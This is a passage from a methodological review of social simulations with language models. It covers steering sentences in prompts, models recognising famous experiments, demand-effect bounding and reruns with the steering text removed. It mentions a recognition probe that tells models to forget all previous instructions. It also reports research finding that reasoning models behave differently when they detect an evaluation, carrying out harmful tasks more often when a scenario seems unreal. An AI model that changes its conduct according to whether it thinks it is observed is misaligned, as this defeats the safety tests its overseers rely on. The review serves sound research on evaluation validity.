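When two models rated all the sums together instead of one at a time, the difference between gains and losses disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. Marks and Vollberg therefore limit their statistical conclusions to the tested configuration "under our prompts".

They also supply a completed copy of GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research with language models that Feuerriegel and colleagues published in 2026. If more researchers used such checklists, audits like the PIMMUR review could exclude fewer studies for missing prompts. However, a researcher can complete the checklist and report a steering instruction word for word without noticing the problem.

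### When every wording contains the same instruction

Testing many wordings won't reveal steering if they all steer the model the same way. In the original allotment prompt, Daniel read, "When others take more than their share, you should do the same." A researcher might rephrase this as "Follow the other members if they exceed the limit" and "If they take extra, take extra too." Daniel would probably take more water with all three. The results would vary little across wordings, and the researcher would classify the spread of overuse as robust, even though the instruction caused it.

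Steering can make a result look more stable across wordings than an unsteered one. If a model obeys an order in 95 per cent of runs, changing other details of the wording has little effect. A prompt without the order leaves the decision to the model, so its results may well vary more. A reviewer who compared a steered study with an unsteered one only by their stability would prefer the steered one.

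The personas in the Prisoner's Dilemma have this weakness, because all three layouts told the agent to study its opponent for "exploitable patterns". DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved much the same with the paragraph and the list, which is good evidence that this change of layout hardly affected it. But the comparison can't show how often it would have cooperated without that instruction.

To detect steering that all the wordings share, researchers have to include versions that omit or reverse the suspect sentence. Random rewording is unlikely to produce such versions, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of every sentence. Someone has to read the prompt first and decide which sentence to omit or reverse.

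## Can models tell what is being tested, and does it change what they do?

A model can still recognise an experiment after a steering instruction is deleted. Suppose a prompt reads, "You have 10 coins. Offer some of them to a stranger. If the stranger rejects your offer, neither of you gets anything." Nothing in the prompt indicates how much to offer, but it describes the ultimatum game, one of the best-known experiments in economics, and the model's training data probably includes many reports of what people do in it. Whether this spoils an experiment depends on how often models recognise such prompts and whether they then behave differently.

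### The recognition test

*The PIMMUR Principles* checked the simulations in its review against its Unawareness criterion by showing their prompts to six language models. A line in capitals after each prompt told the model to forget all previous instructions. The model then had to infer the user's intention, say whether the design replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". Three language models judged each answer. An answer counted as recognition if it named the right phenomenon and accurately described its mechanism. A study failed if at least three of the six models recognised it.

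The models recognised the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases, from 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.0 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. After the vote, 62.3 per cent of the studies failed. If the judgements had been independent, with the same 65.2 per cent recognition rate, about 88 per cent of the studies would have failed, so the models evidently recognised many of the same prompts.

How recognisable a study was depended heavily on its subject.

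| Subject | Studies that passed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Bargaining, including the ultimatum game | 0.0 |
| Public goods and shared resources | 10.5 |
| Conformity and peer influence | 15.6 |
| Markets and prices | 36.7 |
| Group deliberation | 70.6 |
| Open-ended societies of agents | 87.5 |
| Crowd movement | 100.0 |

Bargaining games have names, fixed rules and a large literature, while a prompt that asks an agent where to walk next has fewer clues to what is being tested. The percentages imply small samples at both ends of the table, with 14 bargaining studies that had usable prompts and either four or eight studies of crowd movement. Even so, chance would very rarely produce a split as extreme as none out of 14 against all of four.

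In the pilot review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 recognised 50.8 per cent of the experiments. The team concludes that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the set of papers also changed, and the experiments in the larger review may be better known. Running the 2026 models on the 39 pilot papers would test this cheaply.

### What the recognition rate leaves open

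The probe gives the model part of the answer by revealing that someone is using it to study a social phenomenon and suggesting that the design may copy a known experiment. An agent inside the simulation gets neither hint.

The team also describes no control prompts, which would be ordinary requests with no experiment behind them. Suppose a real tenants' association asks a model for advice on a vote and mentions that most neighbours are in favour. If the model answers "conformity" to the probe there too, the same answer to the car park study is weak evidence that anything in that prompt looked like an experiment, because the model may just be finding a social science term for whatever it has read.

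Naming the subject of an experiment is also easier than identifying its hypothesis. A model that reads a prompt about passing on a rumour and answers "the spread of rumours" has described the task, but it may be unable to predict whether the researcher expects the rumour to grow, fade or change along the way. Without that prediction, it can't help to confirm the expected result. The judges required an accurate account of the mechanism, which is a stricter standard than naming the subject, but the printed probe has no question about what result the researcher expects.

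The six models were not the ones used in the original simulations. The review covers papers published up to May 2026, and at least three of the six models came out after that. An older model may have failed to recognise what was being tested in cases where a newer one can. The newer models' training data may also include some of the audited papers and their prompts.

A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not have thought about it during the task. There is some evidence that models make the connection without being asked. When the PIMMUR team ran a simulation of friendships and enmities with its original prompts, the agents often cited Heider's balance theory, the theory under study, while deciding whom to like. This was an unusually easy case, because the prompt spelled out who liked whom in the theory's own terms.

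### The dispute over a coordination game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that populations of language models form social conventions by themselves. Their experiment paired agents at random, and each agent chose an option such as F or J. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw only their own past rounds, yet whole populations came to agree on one option.

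Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the agents had already learned the game in training. They showed its rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge on one option.

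Barrie and Törnberg argue from this evidence that nobody can tell whether the agents developed a convention or reproduced what they had read about conventions. They also object that the simulation's code shortened an agent's list of options to the last match, which made repeating that match trivial.

Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that knowing the game doesn't reveal which option to choose. The two options, F and J, earn the same reward, so which one will win isn't in any textbook. They picked a game with equivalent options partly for this reason.

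They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Each model answered five times, and every answer was one player. The difference matters because sticking with a successful choice works for a pair but can divide a group. Suppose Ann and Ben settle on F, while Carl and Dina settle on J. If all four stick to their choice, Ann and Carl will lose points whenever they meet, and the group will never agree. Agents therefore had to abandon choices that had worked for them, the opposite of what the models recommended when asked.

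Two further results suggest that the agents were responding to the history of their own games rather than reciting the textbook answer. A small group of agents that always chose the losing option could overturn an established convention, although a model following the textbook would have kept choosing the winning one. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B switched conventions even without such a group.

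The reply is convincing about the population, but less so about the individual agent. Knowledge of coordination games may well explain why an agent repeats a choice that worked, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that this would be a natural inference from the prompt. But it can't explain which option spreads, or how a minority reverses it. A claim that models form conventions for the same reasons as people would need more evidence than a claim that populations of models form them.

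Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that models can recognize the ultimatum game. In informal trials in early 2024, most models they asked gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Recognition seems to be the biggest problem in games like this one, where the literature reports a typical human answer that a model can copy.

### Naming the experiment

To test whether recognising an experiment changes a model's behaviour, a researcher has to vary the information the model is given, because asking it what it recognises can't establish this. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose does this with a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. Each experiment has a named version, in which the prompt names the psychological effect under study, and a blind version, which presents the same task as a routine exercise. Each version uses either textbook content or invented content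 with the same structure. The design also includes personas, but the results below come from runs without one.

The clearest case is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several people secretly working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about a third of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted agents write the wrong answer into a transcript before the model replies. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of made-up symbols.

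Three other effects come from research on judgement:

- Framing is the tendency to prefer a safe option when a question speaks of gains, such as lives saved, and a gamble when it speaks of losses. The score is the share choosing the safe option in the first case minus the share in the second.
- In anchoring, 0 means that a number shown earlier had no influence on the estimate, and 1 means that the model in effect repeated it.
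- Sunk cost is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent. The score is the resulting increase in the share who continue.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The human figures are Bose's summaries of earlier research.

| Effect | Content | Blind | Named | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity | Textbook | 0.0% | 83.3% | about 37% |
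| Conformity | Invented | 0.0% | 39.2% | |
| Framing | Textbook | 0.020 | 0.619 | about 0.50 |
| Framing | Invented | 0.019 | 0.787 | |
| Anchoring | Textbook | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.49 |
| Anchoring | Invented | 0.951 | 1.010 | |
| Sunk cost | Textbook | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |
| Sunk cost | Invented | 0.000 | 0.000 | |

With 120 trials in each condition, chance can't explain the rise in conformity from 0 to 83.3 per cent. In some replies the model stated the correct answer and then followed the group anyway, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. The framing effect changed almost as much. In the blind version, the model nearly always took the safe option. Once the prompt named the effect, it took the safe option in 99.4 per cent of runs when the question was worded in terms of gains and in 37.5 per cent when it was worded in terms of losses.

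Naming the effect in the prompt made essentially no difference to anchoring or sunk cost. A model that acted out whatever effect the prompt mentioned would have shown both. However, the sunk cost prompts stated that abandoning the project was cheaper, which may have made the effect unlikely to appear.

The remaining experiment asked the model to divide points between its own group and another. Naming the study changed how often the model refused to take part. Refusals rose from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent when the groups were based on a taste for Klee or Kandinsky, as in the original research, and fell from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent when the groups were openly fictional. Bose nearly missed this because the software couldn't read curly apostrophes and had recorded the refusals as formatting errors. If the model refuses more often in one version than the other, the remaining answers can't be compared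 fairly.

These results come from very few models. Bose ran the conformity experiment on three, and naming the experiment had no such effect on Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, which conformed in less than 1 per cent of trials either way. The other four effects come from gpt-oss-120B alone, and the framing result comes from one textbook scenario and one invented one.

### Recognition or instruction?

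The textbook version of the conformity experiment closely reproduces Asch's task, and gpt-oss-120B could presumably have named it if asked, yet the model conformed in none of the blind trials. If it could have named the task, then a prompt can fail the recognition test without producing the famous result, and the 65.2 per cent figure overstates how many simulations recognition has distorted.

The zero conformity rate could also mean that the model recognised Asch's trick and answered correctly to avoid falling for it, much as Orne suspected of some participants. The invented version is evidence against this, though not decisive, because its symbols were less likely to remind the model of Asch and the rate was still zero.

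It is also unclear why naming the experiment had such a large effect. The name may have helped the model recognise the experiment and play the part of a typical participant. Or it may have worked as an instruction, if the model took the word "conformity" in "conformity experiment" to describe what the user wanted. In that case, the named prompt contains something close to a steering instruction, and the result is further evidence of obedience.

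Bose proposes a test to separate these explanations, but hasn't run it. The researcher would show the model Asch's task and call it a study of something else. If the label works as an instruction, conformity should disappear. If the model plays along because it recognises the task as an experiment, the false label should matter less and the model should still conform.

Bose suggests calling the conformity task a study of anchoring, but an obedient model could then treat the five wrong answers as the anchor and repeat them, which would look just like conformity. Sunk cost would be a safer label, since nothing in Asch's task resembles a past investment. A further version could say only that the task is a psychology experiment, to test whether models conform even when the prompt doesn't name an effect.

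The results with invented content give mixed evidence about whether the model was recalling the original studies. In the named version, conformity fell by more than half when symbols replaced the lines, which is consistent with the model partly recalling Asch's study. The framing effect grew instead, so the model can't simply have been repeating the original study's figures. It could still have been drawing on the general pattern that framing experiments produce a difference.

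Telling a model about an experiment can move it closer to human behaviour or further from it. When Gui and Toubia told a model that prices were random, without naming an expected result, its answers moved closer to those of real shoppers. But when a prompt named conformity, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate rose from well below the human rate to more than twice that rate.

### What people do when they know the hypothesis

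Recent evidence suggests that there is little danger in online participants knowing a study's hypothesis, though psychologists have worried about this since Orne. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told only some of them the hypothesis in advance. Among the others, 33 per cent later picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about twice as many as would by guessing.

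In one experiment, people chose between news articles from different outlets. Some read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others read the opposite prediction. Neither statement detectably changed the outlet's effect on their choices.

Participants could produce the expected result when they had a reason to. Mummolo and Peterson offered some of them a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company.

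Inattention is a likely explanation. Many people couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it, and this was more common in the commercial samples. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) likewise objects that demand effects may look harmless only because participants aren't reading carefully. Inattention may protect experiments on people, but a language model is much less likely to overlook a sentence stating the hypothesis.

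### Pushing participants both ways

Researchers who can't remove demand effects can still estimate how large they might be. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) does this by deliberately pushing participants in both directions.

They explain the problem with a game in which a participant divides $10 with a stranger. Suppose the participant would naturally give $4 whether or not the stranger knows that someone is making this choice. If the stranger knows, the participant guesses that the researcher wants to see generosity and gives $5. If the stranger doesn't know, the participant guesses that the researcher expects selfishness and gives nothing. The researcher then reports a difference of $5, although the true difference is zero. Random assignment doesn't help, because the treatment itself causes the guess.

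de Quidt and colleagues add a sentence to the instructions saying that they expect participants to give more than they normally would, or less. If a⁻ is the average gift after the request for less, and a⁺ the average after the request for more, the natural gift a should lie in between:

a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

For the difference between two conditions, numbered 1 and 0, the limits combine the opposite extremes:

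a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ a₁ − a₀ ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

Suppose, with invented results for the same example, people give between $3 and $6 when the stranger knows and between $0 and $5 when the stranger doesn't. The true difference then lies between $3 − $5 = −$2 and $6 − $0 = $6. Since this range includes zero, the researcher can't rule out that the reported $5 is entirely a demand effect.

The method fails if the added sentence is weaker than the cue it has to overcome. In a mathematical model of how participants guess, de Quidt and colleagues represent the belief about what the researcher wants as a number from −1 (certainly less) to 1 (certainly more). If the original instructions suggest "more" with strength p, and the added sentence says "less" with strength q, the belief becomes

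(p − q) / (1 − pq).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the result is about −0.24, so the participant now leans towards giving less than they naturally would, and a⁻ is a valid lower limit. If q is 0.2 instead, the result is about 0.11, so the participant still leans towards giving more, and a⁻ may be too high to be a lower limit.

People who respond to the request must also move in the direction it asks. Most people did so or didn't respond at all. The *Online Appendix* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth reports that, in a version where the same people chose with and without a request to give more, 7 out of 266 gave less with the request.

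Across eleven standard tasks, the average answer differed by 0.13 standard deviations between participants told "we expect" a higher answer and those told "we expect" a lower one. (A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.) The difference rose to 0.6 with a stronger version, which told participants they would "do us a favor" by answering higher or lower. In a typing task, the conclusion that pay increases effort held even with the stronger version.

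Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested a worst case in which a dishonest researcher pushes the two groups in an experiment in opposite directions. They tried this on four classic comparisons, in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and none of the effects disappeared or reversed. The three preregistered studies in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with 2,254 participants, found no evidence of demand effects. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and judge that good design is normally enough, with bounding for the remaining cases.

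These findings don't show that language models would be unaffected by knowing the hypothesis. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, telling people the hypothesis made no detectable difference, but naming the effect moved gpt-oss-120B by 83 percentage points. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that responds so strongly to the name of an effect needs its own test.

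Researchers could apply the bounding method to a model by pairing a sentence that pushes it one way with one that pushes it the other way. The table gives a hypothetical example with two models in the allotment study. Each model reads a log showing either overuse or compliance, and a sentence saying the researchers expect the model to take either less water than usual or more.

| | Overuse log, less / more | Compliance log, less / more | Effect of the overuse log |
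| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 68 / 80 litres | 48 / 56 litres | 12 to 32 litres |
| Model B | 20 / 150 litres | 10 / 140 litres | −120 to 140 litres |

For model A, a demand effect can't explain the whole result, because the lowest estimate is still 12 litres. For model B, the method gives almost no information. The wide range shows that a cue in the original prompt could have distorted model B's answers, but not that one did. The more obedient the model, the more the researcher has to rely on keeping cues out of the prompt.

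The assumption that requests shift answers in the intended direction may also fail for models. A model that treats "we expect you to use more water" as a test of its fairness might use less, and the true value could then lie outside the limits. Running the prompt without either sentence is a partial check, because that answer should fall between the other two.

### Recognising an evaluation

A model can also detect that it is being tested without identifying what the test is for. This matters for the stress tests of blackmail and sabotage, whose results are meant to be evidence of how models behave outside the laboratory.

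*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reviews research on this, including *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* by Abdelnabi and colleagues. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by being observed.) Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. When they detected an evaluation, they refused more requests if they thought someone was auditing them, and complied with more if they thought the situation was hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised that the prompt wasn't real.

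The direction of the error therefore depends on how the model interprets the scenario. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs when it treats the scenario as real and in 20 per cent when it recognises that the scenario is staged. If it recognises this in half the runs, the researcher will report 15 per cent, which is too high. If it instead suspects an audit in those runs and behaves perfectly, the researcher will report 5 per cent, which is too low. A model that recognises nearly every test could look safe or dangerous for reasons that have little to do with how it treats real users.

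Counting only the runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test may not correct for this, because that reasoning can be incomplete and the scenarios a model believes may differ in other ways from those it doesn't. Randomly varying how realistic the scenario looks, while keeping the temptation the same, would give a fairer comparison. A cruder version would name the evaluation outright, as PsyAgentBench's named prompts nearly do.

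### Keeping the model unaware

The simplest remedy is to stop asking directly about what is being studied. In the simulation of friendships and enmities, the original prompt contained a list of who liked whom and a question about whether the agent's new opinion of someone would be "negative or positive". The PIMMUR team instead had the agents talk to each other and then write down their impressions in their own words, which a program scored as positive or negative. The team also left its measurement questions out of the agents' memories, so that agents couldn't use a question from one round to work out what was being studied in the next.

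Indirect questions make measurement less precise. A program that scores the tone of a text can misread a polite insult, and an agent may mention something other than what the researcher wanted to know. Researchers should check the scores against human readers' judgements before treating a change in scores as a change in behaviour.

Replacing the details of a famous experiment with invented ones leaves its structure unchanged. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that replacing the options in a coordination game with unusual characters would prevent a model from recognising the game. They would prefer a completely new game, but it would have no established human result for comparison, so the researcher would have to run the experiment on people as well.

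New content can also change the task. In PsyAgentBench, the anchor did not affect gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities, but the model more or less repeated the anchor when the quantities were invented. Bose notes that this may be sensible, since the anchor was the only information available. A researcher who had switched to invented quantities only to avoid recognition would have reported a very large bias. Questions the model can partly answer would be a better test, and are closer to what most people face in anchoring studies.

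Barrie and Törnberg mention two ways to look for prior knowledge without asking the model about it. One is to measure how well the model predicts the prompt's text, since unusually good predictions suggest it has seen something similar. The other is to search its internal activity for signs of the relevant concept. Both would avoid the hints in the recognition test's wording, but Barrie and Törnberg regard their use in social simulations as an open question.

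A more drastic solution is to use a model whose training data can't include the experiment. The PIMMUR team suggests models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data stops at 1930. That predates Heider's theory, published in 1946, and Asch's later work on conformity. If such a model still behaved as the theory predicts, nobody could attribute the result to the study being in its training data.

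The team has proposed this but not tried it. Historical models are small, so a failure to reproduce an effect might only mean that the model didn't understand the task. Teaching one to follow instructions with modern examples could also bring back some of the knowledge the researcher wanted to exclude. And if a model's training text ended in 1930, the prompt for a social media simulation would have to explain what social media is, and the researcher would have to audit that explanation too.

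## Do reported results survive when the steering text is removed?

Rewording a prompt can leave the steering in place, so in the removal test, researchers delete the suspect sentence and rerun the experiment with the same model, personas, number of runs and remaining wording. If the result doesn't change, the sentence probably did no harm, even if an auditor objected to it. If the result shrinks, the size of the drop estimates how much of the original result the sentence produced.

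A three-arm design makes the test more informative. It compares the original prompt, the same prompt without the steering sentence, and a prompt with a reversed instruction. In the allotment study, the original sentence told Daniel to take more than his share when others did. The reversed instruction could be, "When others take more than their share, take less to make up for it." Each arm needs both versions of the water log, because the study's result is the difference between them. The figures below are invented.

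| Arm | Overuse log | Compliance log | Effect of the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sentence | 95 litres | 50 litres | 45 litres |
| Sentence removed | 60 litres | 50 litres | 10 litres |
| Instruction reversed | 25 litres | 50 litres | −25 litres |

Here the sentence accounts for 35 of the 45 litres, and an effect of 10 litres remains. The reversed arm measures how far the model follows such instructions, much as de Quidt and colleagues pushed people both ways to bound the size of demand effects. It is most useful when deleting the sentence changes nothing. Suppose the effect is 45 litres with or without the sentence. If the reversed instruction lowers the effect to −25 litres, the model clearly follows instructions of this kind and would have copied the other members without being told to. If the reversed instruction changes nothing either, the model may be ignoring that part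 of the prompt.

### Five reruns

The team behind *The PIMMUR Principles* reran five published simulations, first with the original prompts and then with versions that met its criteria.

| Simulation | Suspect text | What the team changed | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake news | An order to show confirmation bias | Deleted the order | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Telephone game | "as accurately as possible" | Deleted the phrase | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
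| Social balance | A list of who likes whom, and a direct question about each relationship | Replaced both with conversation, and gave the agents personalities | Llama 3 70B |
| Herd effect | A statement of what other agents answered | Replaced it with conversation | GPT-4o mini |
| Network growth | The number of friends each agent has | Replaced it with conversation, and gave the agents profiles | GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original |

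Only the first two reruns isolate the effect of removing the steering text. In the other three, the team redesigned how the agents learn about each other, so a different result could have several causes.

The team chose the five papers because they had released complete code, broke the rule on steering or the rule on recognition, and compared their agents with people. Because this wasn't a random sample, the reruns can show that such faults sometimes change a result, but not how often they do among the hundreds of studies in the review. The team also didn't rerun any studies that had passed the audit, and replacing a plain statement with a conversation might weaken the result of a sound study too.

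### Fake news

*From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024) simulates how attitudes to false stories change as people talk to each other, and presents language models as a promising tool against fake news. Its prompt included the confirmation bias instruction mentioned earlier, which read in part, "You are more inclined to believe information aligning with your pre-existing beliefs".

The PIMMUR team gave 30 agents names, ages and personality traits, and planted a false story with two of them. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, reflected on what it had heard, and decided whether to believe the story. The team used six stories and ran each three times under each condition. At the end, an average of 56.1 per cent of agents believed the story with the original prompt, compared with 32.8 per cent when the steering instruction was removed.

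This is the clearest of the five cases because the arms differed only in the instruction. The instruction raised the share of agents who believed the story by 23.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 11.5 to 35.1. The paper's claim that belief convergence "largely collapsed" is too strong, because a third of the agents still believed the story.

The paper reports t(17) = 4.35 and P = 0.011, but that t value implies a P value of about 0.0004. The two numbers probably come from different tests. A paired test, which compares each story with itself, makes sense because some stories are much easier to believe than others, and with 18 runs it has the reported 17 degrees of freedom. An unpaired test that treats the printed spreads as standard deviations gives t(34) = 2.68 and P = 0.011. The instruction made a difference under either test. Still, the 18 runs cover only six stories,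 so they are weaker evidence about fake news in general than 18 separate stories would be.

The reversed arm is harder to interpret because the paper describes its instruction in two different ways. The quoted instruction is to be "more inclined to believe information that contradicts your pre-existing beliefs", but the methods section describes an instruction to avoid confirmation bias and stay objective. An agent that obeys the first might accept a story because it sounds wrong, while an objective agent should ask for evidence.

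It's also unclear why telling agents to show confirmation bias should spread fake news. An agent that has never heard a story has no belief in it to protect, and if the story contradicts what it already thinks, the instruction should make it more sceptical. Agents that have accepted the story might cling to it, or the instruction might lead the model to play a gullible person. The final share of believers could be high for either reason, so it is a poor measure of confirmation bias under any prompt.

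#### Would any change of wording have done the same?

Deleting a sentence also makes a prompt shorter and changes its tone. To check whether this mattered, the PIMMUR team reworded the fake news prompts without changing their meaning, altering about as much text as the deletion had. The agents became somewhat more sceptical overall, but the arms still differed by 16.1 points (interval 8.2 to 24.1). In these runs, the agents without the instruction behaved more like those with the reversed instruction than like those with the original.

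The check supports the claim that the instruction itself caused the difference. The effect fell from 23.3 to 16.1 points, which suggests that its size depends on the wording, but the two intervals overlap enough that the fall could be chance. The reported P value of 0.009 is again inconsistent with the test statistic, since t(17) = 4.48 implies a much smaller P value.

#### An earlier test with a weak and a strong instruction

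Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had already made a similar comparison by adding a weak or strong instruction to a neutral prompt instead of removing one. Ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. The weak instruction, which was almost the same as the fake news sentence, told agents that they would be "more likely to believe information that supports your beliefs". The strong one told them to "completely dismiss" information that contradicted their beliefs.

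Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the results for 15 topics, each worded once as a false claim and once as a true one. The spread is the standard deviation of the agents' final opinions.

| Instruction | Spread, false claims | Spread, true claims | Average opinion of false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 | −1.33 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 | −0.96 |
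| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 | −0.90 |

The agents began evenly divided, with a spread of 1.49. Without either instruction, they moved towards agreement, usually on the correct answer. With the strong instruction, they ended as divided as they had started, or nearly so. This is expected, because an agent that dismisses every opposing argument has no reason to change its mind. With the weak instruction, agents also rejected false claims less firmly. This difference is in the same direction as the PIMMUR result, but with only 15 topics, a difference of this size could be chance.

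Chuang and colleagues' instruction is legitimate because they say openly that they induced the bias, and they use it to study what biased agents do. Later authors who cite the result have to mention that the bias was induced, as *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) does in writing that the networks fragment "once confirmation bias is induced".

A removal test doesn't show which version is closer to human behaviour, and the PIMMUR team gives no human figure to compare with its 56.1 and 32.8 per cent. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) uses a design that could provide one. Each of 391 people read three messages from peers on a topic such as universal basic income, and a matching agent received the same messages and the person's profile. The people's opinions moved only slightly, towards more balanced positions. As the title suggests, the agents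 reproduced such changes poorly, so a prompt without steering doesn't guarantee human-like answers.

### The telephone game

In the telephone game, each player passes a message to the next, and the message changes on the way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, tested whether a message would also change as it passed along a chain of 15 agents. They based their expectations on research with people, in which messages become distorted and shorter.

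Liu and colleagues' prompt asked each agent to pass the message on "in your own words as accurately as possible". Even so, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning classed 75.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's messages as distorted, and human judges classed 45.5 per cent as distorted. For GPT-4, the figures were 0 and 9.5 per cent. The messages became longer instead of shorter. Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents were more accurate than people but still tended to distort.

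The PIMMUR team ran 20 texts through chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents, five times in each condition. Messages lost their original meaning faster without the request for accuracy (β = 0.011, P < 0.0001). The team takes this as evidence that the "high-fidelity rumor chains" in earlier work were an artefact of the prompt. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that agents are more accurate than people. But removing the request also strengthened the distortion that Liu and colleagues had predicted, so the rerun supports that part of their paper.

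Whether the comparison with people was fair depends on what the people were told. Human players normally try to get the message right. If the researchers in the human studies also asked them to be accurate, the agents should receive the same request, and deleting it would make the comparison less fair.

The other half of the instruction, "in your own words", is equally suspect. A language model can copy a short message perfectly, and Liu and colleagues say they worded the prompt to make agents paraphrase instead. Without the phrase, the chain would still run, but the distortion might disappear. Under the PIMMUR coding rule, the phrase therefore also counts as a steering instruction, and it steers towards the expected result. A fuller removal test would have four arms, with the full instruction, each half alone, and neither half.

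In the third arm, the team told agents to be "as inaccurate as possible" and found no statistical difference between these chains and the ones without an instruction (β = 0.044, P = 0.079). This doesn't show that the two were equal. The estimate is four times as large as the difference from the original arm, and its 95 per cent interval, from about −0.005 to 0.093, is compatible with both no difference and a large one. It's also odd that the second estimate is nearly ten times less precise than the first when every arm had 100 chains, so the two coefficients may not measure the same thing.

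The choice of model also limits the result. In the original study, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 lowered the automatic measure of distortion from 75.8 per cent to zero. The PIMMUR team tested only GPT-3.5, so the rerun doesn't show whether a stronger model would start to distort messages once the phrase was removed. The same doubt applies to the other reruns, because the models named for them all date from 2023 and 2024.

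### Social balance

In Heider's balance theory, people try to keep their friendships consistent. The friend of a friend should be a friend, and so should the enemy of an enemy. A group of three is balanced if all three like each other, or if two friends share an enemy. In a looser version, three mutual enemies also count as balanced.

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, told three agents how they felt about each other and asked them to update each relationship over ten rounds. Each agent started out either liking or disliking each of the other two, and the feeling didn't have to be mutual, so there were 2⁶ = 64 possible starting points. Cisneros-Velarde ran each ten times. The agents often ended in balance, although nothing in the prompt told them to aim for it.

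The PIMMUR team redesigned this simulation of friendships and enmities to stop models from recognising the theory. The team replaced the direct questions with written impressions scored by a program. It also gave the agents names and personalities and had them work out from conversation who was on good terms with whom. The share of the 640 runs with balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent.

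The team concludes that balance "vanishes" without the theoretical template, but the agents still reached it more often than they would have by chance. Only five of the 64 possible outcomes are balanced, so agents that chose at random would reach balance in about 8 per cent of runs.

Friendliness alone could produce balanced groups. The team found that agents in the new design tried to keep their friends, and often stayed friends with two people who disliked each other. Suppose each of the six feelings is positive 84 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All six will then be positive in 0.84⁶, or 35 per cent, of groups, and each of those groups counts as balanced even though no agent has followed Heider's rules. To check whether friendliness explains the result, the team would have to report how many of the balanced groups contained a shared enemy.

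#### Which change caused the fall?

The team tried to separate the causes with an ablation, adding or removing parts of the design to measure the effect of each. Letting the agents interact made a negligible difference by itself. Adding personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and the changes meant to prevent recognition lowered it by 26.

The 26 points are nearly the whole drop from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. The paper calls the versions incremental, so the figure probably includes the effect of the personalities. In that case, giving the agents personalities caused more than half of the drop, and the measures against recognition accounted for only about 12 points. The paper nevertheless attributes the whole difference to the models' awareness of the theory.

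Even those 12 points may have another cause. The new design hid the theory by no longer telling the agents who liked whom. An agent that doesn't know Ben and Carl are enemies can't apply the rule about enemies of enemies, whether or not it knows Heider's theory. A fairer test would still give the agents this information but disguise the theory, perhaps by having each agent read a few letters that make the friendships and feuds obvious.

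The scoring program is another possible cause, because misreading one description out of six can make a balanced group look unbalanced. If the program had a 10 per cent chance of misreading each description, it would read all six correctly in only 53 per cent of groups. But the ablation is evidence against this explanation, because the paper lists the program as part of the interaction change, which had little effect alone.

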